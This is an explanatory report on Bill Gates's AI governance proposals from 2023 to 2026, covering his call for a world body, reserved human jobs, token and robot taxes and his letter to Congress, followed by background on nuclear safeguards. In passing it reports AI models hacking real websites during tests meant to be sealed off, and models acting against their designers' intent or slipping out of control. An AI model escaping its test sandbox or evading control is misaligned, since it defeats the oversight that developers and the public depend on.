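# Bill Gates's proposals for global AI governance and the reception of technology leaders as policy voices

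## Who Gates is and how his view of AI rules changed from 2023 to 2026

Bill Gates, born in 1955, is an American businessman and philanthropist who founded the software company Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975. In August 2026 he called for a new international organisation to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). His proposal is part of the debate over AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Much of that debate concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, though a model may fall well behind newer ones within months.

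Some AI governance is voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit their strongest models for government testing up to 30 days before launch, and GeekWire reported that it bars officials from turning the scheme into a licence requirement. Gates wants much stronger governance through an international organisation, which is a standing body that states create by agreement, with members, a budget and defined powers.

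Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, describes his life as two jobs. The first was Microsoft, where he was chief executive until 2000, the year a federal court found that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly. The second, full time since 2008, is giving away the fortune he made there. He does this through the Gates Foundation, which works largely on health in poor countries and, by his estimate in early 2025, spent about $9 billion a year. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but said in February 2025, in PBS's *Bill Gates on Trump, AI, and a Life of Revolutionizing Tech* (2025), that he still advised the company.

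His personal reputation has suffered as well. Early in 2026, the release of emails belonging to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew new attention to Gates's dealings with him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times interview, Gates pulled out of an AI conference that February and answered questions from a U.S. House committee for six hours in June. GeekWire added that he faced no accusation of wrongdoing. His August essay on AI brought him his first large burst of publicity after the committee session.

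### From the first demonstrations to the 2023 essays

Gates had worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2016, according to Fortune (2023). He opposed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later recalled him predicting that the company would "burn this billion dollars", as Windows Central reported.

A demonstration in 2022 changed Gates's mind about AI. He had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could get a top score on a high-school biology exam, and he expected this to take two or three years. The Nightly quotes him recalling that "they finished it in just a few months". In a March 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, he wrote that he had just seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands. The essay, which SHRM reposted as *The Age of AI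 has Begun*, was warm in tone. Gates wrote that AI would be like having an extra white-collar worker on hand and would help people in sales, service and document handling work more efficiently.

That same month, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. Gates rejected the idea. Fortune (2023) reported in May that he thought a moratorium was unlikely to succeed with so many companies and countries competing, and that he feared what would follow, such as AI-driven cyberattacks, if "the bad guys get ahead of the good guys". His objection concerned compliance and left open whether a pause that everybody obeyed would be a good thing, a question he returned to three years later.

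Gates first mentioned a world body in July 2023, when he wrote in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* that governments should consider creating a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It was a single suggestion in a long essay about other things, and he did not say what such a body would inspect or who would have to join. He mostly argued for calm, pointing out that cars were dangerous when they were new and that societies responded with rules of the road instead of a ban. He closed by saying that the best reason to think people could manage AI's risks was that "we have done it before", a line quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* (2023).

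TIME listed the five risks Gates covered: misinformation and deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, AI systems that make things up or show bias, and students who might never learn to write or think for themselves. Loss of control over AI systems was not on the list, though Gates did raise it at the start of the essay. He asked what would happen if a future AI decided it no longer needed humans and called the question fair, then devoted the rest of the essay to nearer problems.

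### The remarks of 2024 and 2025

He was more definite about control on 22 January 2024, in *Bill Gates* (2024), an episode of the podcast Leading. Its hosts are Alastair Campbell, once Tony Blair's press secretary, and Rory Stewart, a former British government minister. Gates told them the trouble was "not the AIs getting out of control" but people with ill intent having the more powerful AIs. PC Gamer's *The key thing is that the good guys have better AIs* reports the rest of the exchange, in which Gates said nobody was going to stop AI development globally. Someone could propose "a world army to go around and invade computer labs", he said, but few people were pushing for that. He wanted the good side to stay ahead, with defensive AI at least as strong as the attackers'. He also thought governments had less control over AI than they once had over microprocessors, because companies were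 now paying for the research.

The joke about a world army does not contradict Gates's call for a world organisation, though the two are sometimes hard to reconcile. The joke was about forcing research to stop, whereas an agency could inspect laboratories while they carry on working. He did not mention such an agency on the programme.

He also did not bring it up in three long interviews in early 2025, when he was promoting a memoir. Around the end of January, he spoke to David Remnick for the New Yorker Radio Hour, in WNYC Studios' *Bill Gates on His New Memoir and Dining with Trump at Mar-a-Lago*. He called AI the most profound technology of his lifetime and said that "this one really is scary". He thought people were discussing the problems but had no good answers. He praised OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman for saying that politicians needed to learn about AI and work out the regulations.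 He said politicians were "just slightly paying attention", and he expected AI policy to be the main topic of the 2028 presidential election. All of this was about domestic politics: taxes, jobs, how government might use the technology, and war.

On 11 February 2025 he spoke at the Computer History Museum in California with Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he named a handful of very scary dangers. He had grown up with the threat of nuclear war, and he now added climate change, bioterrorism or a pandemic, and "keeping control of AI in some form". The AI remark was a brief part of a 75-minute conversation, but it fits poorly with what he had said on Leading a year earlier. He also predicted that labour's share of national income would fall a lot, and that governments would have to tax capital to subsidise work. A few minutes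 before that, while discussing falling trust in universities, he had said that big changes to jobs and taxes were coming and that it was "a bit concerning" if people had nobody they trusted to think them through.

In the PBS interview that followed on 17 February, Gates called AI about the most competitive field he had ever seen and said that government needed to stay independent of the technology companies that its AI and antitrust rules affect. He again said nothing about rules between countries.

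By the summer Gates sounded relaxed about AI's effect on work. Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune on 1 August that the speed of AI surprised even Gates, yet he thought higher productivity could free people for smaller school classes or longer holidays, "so it's not a bad thing". His known remarks from 2025 therefore add almost nothing to his July 2023 sentence about a global body, and his developed proposal dates from 2026.

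### The turn in 2026

Gates's annual letter of 9 January 2026 was a halfway point in the change in his view. GeekWire quoted his view that there is "no upper limit" on how intelligent AIs will get, and noted that he compared the situation with his warnings about pandemics before COVID. He ranked bioterrorism first among the risks and disruption of the job market second. In *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, Pringle (2026) reported his fear that AI in the wrong hands could help cause an outbreak on the scale of COVID. He rated the danger of such an attack above that of a natural pandemic. He remained an optimist with "footnotes", however, and expected large gains in health care, climate adaptation and education.

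Seven months later, Gates's caveats had become his main message. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words calling for new national institutions, a new international organisation, reserved jobs and taxes on AI. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he said that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome". This was a marked change for a man who had spent fifty years arguing that innovation makes life better, and he seemed to recognise it. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, he wrote that he had always wished innovation would go faster, but that "with AI, my feelings are more complicated".

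Of the several reasons he has given, the most personal is about programming. Gates told the New York Times of three moments when a new technology had astonished him: the graphical user interface in 1980, OpenAI's demonstration at his house in 2022 of the system that became ChatGPT, and, in 2026, Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes software. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he said it shocked him that such tools were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am". His expertise makes this some evidence of what AI can do in programming, but it is weaker evidence that AI will do as well in nursing or building, where he has no such experience.

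Another reason is that Gates thinks AI is reaching thresholds the industry had set for itself. He told GeekWire that people in AI had for years described five points at which the industry would stop and think hard: when AI made bioweapons easier to build, when it made cyberattacks easier to launch, when people became emotionally dependent on machines, when large numbers of jobs vanished, and when humans began to lose control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. The evidence for the five is uneven. Recent events support him on cyberattacks. Dastin reported for Reuters that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during tests that were meant to be sealed off from the outside world. On jobs, Gates's own essay acknowledges that white-collar work has so far been hurt only modestly, mainly among the young.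 So "in the process of crossing" covers both things that have happened and things he expects.

Gates also complains that the people who run AI companies keep their worries private. He says colleagues tell those who voice them in public that they are hurting the industry while it tries to raise trillions of dollars. Outsiders cannot check his account of private conversations, though several of these executives have voiced fears openly. He also has no faith in voluntary testing of the kind the White House set up in 2026. He said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

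### What changed and what did not

In the podcast that accompanied his GeekWire interview, Gates said he had thought loss of control "would be many years from now", but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He mentioned Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said on another podcast that month that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as those systems grow more capable. Gates's remarks over time suggest that his view changed more slowly than the word "shock" implies. He dismissed the danger in January 2024 but had it on his short list of very scary things by February 2025, well before Claude Code impressed him. In 2026, he came to think it would matter sooner.

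His view on jobs changed more sharply, though not steadily. In February 2025 he foresaw a much smaller role for labour, that August he spoke cheerfully of longer holidays, and a year later he wrote that many jobs would disappear for good. The comparison with earlier technologies had reassured him in 2023, but he now found it misleading. Farm workers' descendants moved over several generations into office jobs that needed human thinking, and AI can do that thinking too. AI has advanced faster than he predicted since the biology exam, and for a long time he saw that mostly as good news.

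Gates proposed a global body in 2023 and again in 2026. He is not known to have argued against one in between, but he did not campaign for it continuously either. He has more consistently doubted that the world will agree to slow down, saying so in May 2023, in January 2024 and again in the August essay. But he opposed the pause proposed in 2023, whereas in 2026 he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide if one existed. He has also become more hopeful about rivals. In 2023 he argued for continuing AI development because other countries would otherwise race ahead. In August 2026 he told Reuters that China might agree to restrict the release of dangerous models if the United States moved first.

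## What Gates proposes: a world organisation, national bodies, reserved jobs and taxes on AI

Gates set out his proposals in an essay published on 26 August 2026, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. He turned some of them into requests to lawmakers in an open letter to the United States Congress on 4 December. The essay is the broader text and the one in which he describes the world organisation. It starts from the complaint that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. Among his own ideas for one, he puts new institutions first.

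### The problem as Gates states it

Gates expects many jobs to disappear for good. American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933 and stayed in double figures for much of the decade, but it fell once demand and investment came back. In *Guest essay*, the abridged version of the August text, Gates writes that AI may not push unemployment that high, but that its impact "will not go away with an economic cycle". He thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, and that most of the new jobs will need skills that take years to learn. He expects AI to disrupt sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work early, then tasks such as assessing loan applications and triaging patients. He also expects robots to begin competing with people in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade.

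Gates says competition drives this process. When a company replaces staff with AI and uses the savings to cut prices, its rivals must do the same or lose customers. If established companies hold back, start-ups will step in. He expects the biggest change when AI can do a job almost without errors, because employers will then no longer need a person to check the work. Lower prices can also create work by raising demand, and Gates accepts this for software engineering, where he expects smaller net losses than elsewhere. His forecast depends on this effect being weak in other fields, which is an open question. Axios reported his conclusion that, without intervention, there will be "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment.

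He also fears that AI will help people who want to cause harm. Instructions for bombs, computer viruses and biological weapons were online long before AI became common, but AI makes them much easier to act on, even for criminals with little skill. In computer security, a model that finds a flaw for a company to fix will also find it for a thief, and Gates writes that "we haven't been able to separate those abilities from benign usage". AI also gives governments weapons that kill without a human decision and cheaper ways to carry out surveillance and manipulate opinion.

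He uses the same heading for the AI systems themselves, which "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". *BGF*, a reply to the essay from the think tank Boston Global Forum, adds that he raises the possibility of more capable models acting against human interests and slipping out of control. Threats of punishment may deter a criminal who misuses a model, but when the model itself acts in unintended ways there may be no criminal to deter, so any check has to apply to the developer.

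The last main risk Gates describes is to children and relationships. He recalls that as a boy in Seattle he had few friends, and that learning to get on with other people took hard work and his mother's help. He doubts he would have made the effort if he'd had an AI companion that was always available and never got angry. He also mentions a preliminary study that linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, especially among young people. The link doesn't show whether AI weakens thinking or weaker thinkers use more AI, and according to the Boston Global Forum, Gates calls the evidence small and mixed. He thinks China is ahead on this issue. Its rules ban designs that foster emotional dependence and forbid minors to have AI relatives or romantic partners.

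### New institutions at home and abroad

Gates wants new institutions because AI's effects span the responsibilities of many existing ones. A labour ministry may understand the job market but know little about security risks, and a business regulator may notice that a few companies dominate a market but miss their products' effects on teenagers. He compares the task with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was the largest since the Second World War but served only national security. AI "will require much, much more", he wrote, because it also affects employment, schools, taxes, energy, elections, public health and policing.

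At home, Gates wants bodies "that can set priorities across government agencies". In a short passage quoted in *Notes on Bill Gates’ AI manifesto* (Alexander, 2026), he adds that "an international organization will need to be built in parallel" with these national bodies. He argues that even a country with good rules will "still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner. The organisation would be unlike any that exists, but it could borrow from the inspection of nuclear programmes, the regulation of international aviation and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. It "will need elements of all three and more". The new body would therefore have at least three different jobs, since nuclear inspectors check compliance, aviation rules set common standards and the ozone agreements phase out harmful products.

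Gates is more specific about how to begin. He wants national leaders to regularly bring together economists, technologists, labour experts, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions are failing and what new powers governments need. He also wants the countries that host the leading AI developers or "control critical parts of the supply chain" to start meeting now to agree on norms, "before competitive pressure makes it harder for them to cooperate".

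Gates does not name these countries, but he presumably has a small group in mind, because the leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A small group can agree faster than the whole United Nations. But it would leave out nearly all the poor countries where his foundation works, although he wants low-income countries to share fully in the benefits of AI.

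The timetable is also a difficulty, because Gates thinks the framework will take years to build but says the industry is already crossing its own danger lines. On the international side, his main answer to that gap is the early talks, but a shared norm doesn't bind anyone who decides to ignore it. He seems aware of the problem, and concedes that people may fairly ask whether global institutions are up to the task when governments are slow and divided. He also writes that some cooperation between the United States and China will be necessary.

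Gates would give the work to elected officials, together with educators, health workers and community leaders, rather than have AI companies lead it. He welcomes the fact that some companies propose solutions, but writes that parts of the problem lie outside their expertise and that in a democracy "it's not their role to decide these things". He also sees a place for religious leaders and praises Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as a strong foundation.

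### Human Reserved

Gates uses the term "Human Reserved" for work that society keeps for people even when machines could do it. According to GeekWire's summary of the essay, he compares this to a nature reserve, where a country could put roads and buildings but chooses not to because it would lose too much.

Gates would reserve some jobs for people because of the nature of the work. His father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020, and near the end his carers knew when he was hungry even if he could not tell them. Gates thinks no robot should have had that job. He also writes that nothing technical prevents a robot from telling a patient that she has an incurable disease, "yet it shouldn't".

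Gates would reserve other work to protect the people who now do it. A 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction cannot be expected to simply move to a job in a care home and find it fulfilling. This is a weaker reason to reserve jobs because it fades as those workers retire. Gates allows for this by suggesting that some jobs be set aside now and AI phased in over years or decades, with a commitment to keep some of those jobs permanently. In education and mental health care, he expects a person to be in charge and to use AI.

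He gave interviewers a figure of 40 per cent for how much work this might cover, but he did not measure it the same way each time. In the Reuters interview that AsiaOne carried as *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026), he said society should reserve up to 40 per cent of current jobs. He told GeekWire that he had been discussing with Anthropic's chatbot Claude how to get the human share of work up to 40 per cent, with shorter working days and earlier retirement to spread the work among more people. The two measures give different results if working hours fall. If 100 people work 40 hours a week, reserving 40 of their jobs reserves 1,600 hours of work. At 30 hours a week, the same 1,600 hours would employ 53 people. He did not explain in either interview why the target should be 40 per cent.

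Gates lists the questions he cannot answer: who decides which jobs to reserve, by what criteria, how to stop companies from using robots anyway, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not. He says people must work these out in public.

Human Reserved conflicts with Gates's international plans over trade. A country could reserve nursing for people whatever its neighbours did, because bedside care can't be imported. But a country that reserved furniture-making or telephone support would have to tax or block cheaper automated imports, or lose the jobs it meant to protect. Most of Gates's own examples (care, medicine, construction) are local work, which is easier to reserve.

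### Taxes on tokens and robots

American employers pay payroll tax on workers' wages but not on robots, and they can usually deduct a robot's full price at once as a business expense. Gates argues that the tax system therefore encourages companies to use machines instead of workers. He would tax robots and tokens, the small units of text or data that an AI model processes.

The tax system does favour replacing workers with robots, but by less than Gates's description suggests, because employers can deduct wages as well. The remaining advantage comes mostly from the payroll tax. In Gates's own example, a $20-an-hour worker loses out to a $10-an-hour robot. The employer's share of the main US payroll taxes is 7.65 per cent on most wages, so the worker costs about $21.53 an hour. Taxing the robot at the same rate would raise its cost to about $10.77, still half the cost of the worker. To remove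 the financial incentive to choose the robot altogether, a government would have to more than double its original $10 cost. Gates claims only that a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little", which is about right for a modest tax on these figures.

His other reason is revenue, and it may be the better one. People who work fewer hours pay less income tax, so governments would lose money just when more people needed retraining and support. A tax on AI would replace some of the lost revenue.

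Critics object that such a tax is inefficient. Gates accepts the economic argument, but replies that it leaves out the value of work to individuals and society, and that a world with faster innovation can tolerate some waste to keep people employed. GeekWire noted that he had first suggested a robot tax nine years earlier, and that the idea was widely dismissed.

The tax would be harder to collect than to justify. Gates wants it targeted so that it does not slow purely beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but a token count does not show what the tokens were used for. A hospital and a call centre that has just dismissed its staff may process the same number. In the Reuters interview he described a narrower tax, on the revenue of companies that use tokens to replace labour. A tax office would then have to decide when a company has replaced labour, which is awkward with a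 start-up that never employed anyone. The Boston Global Forum points out that a company that runs a model on its own hardware may never receive a bill for tokens, so the tax would fall only on those who buy AI as a service.

### Mandatory review, China and self-regulation

Gates proposed his most concrete rule for AI models in interviews. He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, since that ability could help someone engineer a new disease. The rule would cover free models as well as commercial ones, and would have to stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He called this "kind of like common sense" and complained that nobody had made a specific proposal for it.

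In the New York Times interview reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates spoke of mandatory reviews rather than monitoring, and said he would happily debate anyone who opposed them. Reviewers examine what a model can do, normally before its release, while monitors watch how people use it afterwards and need continuing access to that use. Gates may well want both, but he has not said which authority would do either.

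The phrase "design new molecules" also covers a lot of useful work, since drug-discovery software is made to do this. Gates told Reuters that monitoring would not hinder any tech industry's development. That depends on where governments set the threshold and how much they require of companies whose models cross it. He criticised the White House's voluntary testing scheme for lacking a clear threshold and a consequence, but his own suggestion does not yet include either.

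His condition about removing the monitoring, if applied strictly, would forbid the open release of any model it covers, though he did not say so in August. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy and alter it, so no monitoring is certain to survive. By December he was asking for roughly such a ban.

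Gates opposes leaving such matters to the industry. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said to the New York Times. "No, thanks!" He told GeekWire that most people in AI say they might slow down if everybody else did. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law that binds all of them removes that worry. Governments face the same problem with one another, which is why he turned to China.

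Gates told Reuters in August that he hoped to meet President Xi Jinping on a trip tentatively planned for November. He planned to suggest that governments keep watch on models that could design molecules or help someone mount a biological attack. If the United States moved first to restrict dangerous releases and China agreed, he said, "the whole world would go along with that". This was his judgement, and it does not account for countries that might welcome a developer fleeing stricter rules. He seemed to have less access at home. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his ideas to the Trump administration, he wondered whom at the White House he should talk to.

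Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested testing AI through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Gates told Reuters that governments could use that approach, but he called the debate over it "a silly conversation", like arguing over which restaurant to meet in to discuss taxation. He wanted governments to settle the criteria first, and what would happen when an AI model met them. His order of priorities is reasonable, but governments cannot leave the choice of body open for long, because it determines who applies the criteria and whether anyone must obey.

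### The December 2026 letter to Congress

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates asked the members of the 120th Congress, who take office in January 2027, to take seven steps in their first 100 days. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps in Gates's order, and many of the details below come from *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (The News International, 2026).

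| Step | What Gates asks Congress to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Use AI in Congress | Equip offices to summarise bills, compare versions, analyse budgets and help constituents |
| 2. Improve public services | Fund pilots that can start within 6 to 12 months, with human help for those who need it |
| 3. Put one body in charge | Create a cross-agency office in the executive branch, with independent safety benchmarks and skilled staff |
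| 4. Prepare for job losses | Track the job market better, pay for retraining, and change taxes to favour employing people |
| 5. Regulate the strongest models | Require developers to share safety evaluations before release and to report incidents, and give regulators power to enforce limits |
| 6. Protect children | Set federal standards for AI companions, with age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships |
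| 7. Strengthen defences | Invest against cyberattacks and biological threats, replace vulnerable software, and build an AI-based early warning system |

The third step turns the August essay's proposal for a national body into something Congress could enact. Gates complains that responsibility for AI is scattered across the government. One of his examples, quoted in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026), is that people often cannot tell which agency leads America's defence against bioterrorism.

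The fifth step goes well beyond the existing American scheme, which only asks companies to submit models. Developers would have to share evaluations of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks with the government. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports that Gates would also prohibit releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove their safeguards. His August remarks implied this ban on open release, though "sufficiently powerful" remains undefined.

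The letter is more cautious about work. Marsano (2026) reports in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* that Gates asks lawmakers to consider which "areas of work that should not be automated" they might reserve for people. Fried gives teaching as one of Gates's examples. He asks for tax rules that favour employment, a looser request than a token tax because Congress could meet it by cutting payroll taxes. To support the case for federal money, he cites public jobs in the Great Depression, education for veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions spent during COVID. He also endorses recent proposals for AI rules from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a few months after writing that companies should not take the lead.

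Gates calls for international cooperation, including with China, on AI's cyber and biological risks, but a world organisation is not one of the seven steps. Fried reports that Gates wants progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit of rich democracies in 2027. The News International describes him as urging Congress to legislate while preparing for "international AI governance frameworks". Neither account mentions a new standing body with its own members and powers.

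The intended audience may explain this. Congress can create a federal office by passing a law, but a president has to negotiate with other countries before the United States can join a new organisation. Gates may also have decided to ask for what he could get soonest. Nothing in the coverage suggests that he has dropped the idea, but for now his detailed requests concern American law, and his most specific international request is for progress on two kinds of risk by the 2027 summit.

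### What the proposal leaves open

Gates's essay contains little detail that could be used in a treaty to set up the organisation. He does not say who would belong. The early talks are for countries with leading developers or some control over the supply chain, but he does not say whether the organisation would grow out of that group or admit every state from the start. He says some cooperation between China and the United States is necessary, but does not explain whether the organisation could work if either stayed out.

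The organisation's powers are equally uncertain. It might write voluntary standards, approve models before release, or limit how much computing power a developer may use. Each option fits some part of what Gates has said, but governments would feel very differently about them. Governments would also care about the voting rules. If every member has one vote, the countries that build frontier models could be outvoted on rules that mostly affect them, but if those countries can veto decisions, the organisation will struggle to act against any of them.

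Gates also names no source of funds for a world body. He proposes to spend the revenue from taxes on tokens and robots on domestic retraining and safety-net programmes. A world body would need a lot of money, because people who can test frontier models earn high salaries in the industry they would be inspecting.

The lack of detail on inspection is perhaps the hardest omission to justify, since Gates offers nuclear inspection as a model. Inspectors might need to enter data centres, read a company's internal test results, or run their own tests on an unreleased model, which its owner would guard as a trade secret. Gates has not said which of these he wants, or whether a government could refuse. He also hasn't specified penalties for companies or states. The Boston Global Forum objects that none of his proposals fully sets out enforcement, and that an agreement nobody can verify is only a declaration.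 The objection is right, though the Forum has its own verification scheme to promote.

Gates asks for a process to build the institutions rather than presenting a finished design, which is not unusual in an opening appeal. Supporters of "Gates's world organisation" can therefore imagine anything from an annual conference to a licensing authority.

### One case: a model that can help design a pathogen

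A company could train a general AI model that turns out to be very good at helping people alter viruses. Gates's own main example is biology, and he has some evidence that the danger is near. Faisal reports that in the December letter Gates cites Anthropic's account of five cases in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a researcher spent weeks on experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals.

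The duty in Gates's letter is to share evaluations before release, so a company might not have to tell anyone outside about a model while training it. If the company kept the model for internal use, it might never have to report it, even though a thief or a rogue employee could still gain access to it. A world organisation with inspectors in data centres might notice the model earlier, but Gates does not say that the organisation would have inspectors.

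Next, the company's testers discover what the model can do. If the company is American, it would send the results to the federal government under step five, and the new cross-agency office would make clear which officials should handle them. Those officials would then have to decide how much help from a model is too much. A model that explains a textbook method is hardly a weapon, but one that guides a beginner past every failed experiment might be. Gates wants clear criteria for this but has not proposed any. If the company is based elsewhere, the outcome depends on whether its own government has a similar law. If it has none, the matter would fall to the world organisation, and Gates gives no hint in the essay of what that organisation could do.

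An American regulator with the powers Gates describes could then restrict the model's release. Another government might prefer to allow it, because the company employs many people or the government's own army finds the model useful. Neighbouring countries would share the danger of an outbreak but have no say in the decision. The world organisation might be able to overrule that government, publish a warning, or only invite it to a meeting.

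If the company publishes the weights, most later controls fail. People in dozens of countries can download them within hours, and fining the company does not delete the copies. Gates's December proposal would prohibit such a release in the United States, but he has not explained how to stop one elsewhere.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still monitor how people use it. If a user in another country asks for help with a virus and the company's software flags the conversation, the company can close the account. It may be less sure whom to tell, since the user could be a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and the police who could find out are in a different country from the company. Gates asks for incidents to be reported to American authorities. Running a shared reporting channel between countries would be an obvious task for the world organisation he proposes, but he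 has not assigned it that task.

The user now needs physical material, and may order synthetic DNA from a supplier in a third country. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make suppliers screen such orders, as reported in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, observed that they were seeking protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. Screening works whichever model the user consulted, including one with no monitoring. But an American law would not oblige a foreign supplier to check an order from a foreign customer.

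If all of this fails and people fall ill, the early warning system in step seven might detect the outbreak sooner, and health ministries and the World Health Organization would have to respond. Gates does not say how his new organisation would share that work with them, or what would happen to the government that allowed the model's release.

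## How nuclear inspection, aviation rules and the ozone treaty work, and what would carry over to AI

Gates wants a world AI organisation to draw on three systems that oversee different things. Nuclear inspectors keep track of a material, aviation auditors examine national regulators, and the ozone treaty limits what countries may produce and trade. AI is similar to each case in some respects, but much of how these systems work depends on physical facts that do not hold for software.

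### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs a system of declarations, accounting and inspections called safeguards. Safeguards rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, they have a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards (IAEA, 2022).

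The state first reports what nuclear material it has, and it submits the design of any new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors visit to check the first report, then return for routine inspections, some unannounced. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, they compare a plant's operating records with the state's reports, measure the stock, take environmental samples, and fit tamper-proof seals and cameras. If the state's explanations leave gaps, the agency may carry out a special inspection.

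The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, they have to judge whether the missing half-kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. This gets harder as plants get bigger. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, which is one reason the agency also needs seals and cameras.

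The importance of missing material depends on the "significant quantity", which the agency defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists the values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. The large plant's measurement error comes to ten significant quantities.

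Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the significant quantity for the least material that could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's. The IAEA tries to inspect often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the figure would mean about twice as many inspections for an agency already short of money, so the threshold is partly a budget decision. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* goes further, arguing that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high.

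For decades the agency mostly checked what states had declared. The weakness of this approach became clear in 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had accepted safeguards. They relied partly on help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). The agency responded with a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol, and its board approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts a protocol must report on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples outside declared sites. However, states do not have to sign a protocol.

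If inspectors find a breach, they tell the director general, who reports it to the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors. Under the agency's statute, the board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

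### Where safeguards have failed

The Vienna think tank VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. That is a small number for half a century, though it excludes any undetected programmes. One of the six was North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

The current test is Iran, which the board found in non-compliance in June 2025 because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the resolution also made it a matter for the Security Council that the director general could not confirm Iran's programme was peaceful. Inspectors did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the resolution, and the United States soon joined.

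The board did not formally report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026. Russia and China voted against the resolution and could veto any action by the Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the stock remains at one site but cannot verify this.

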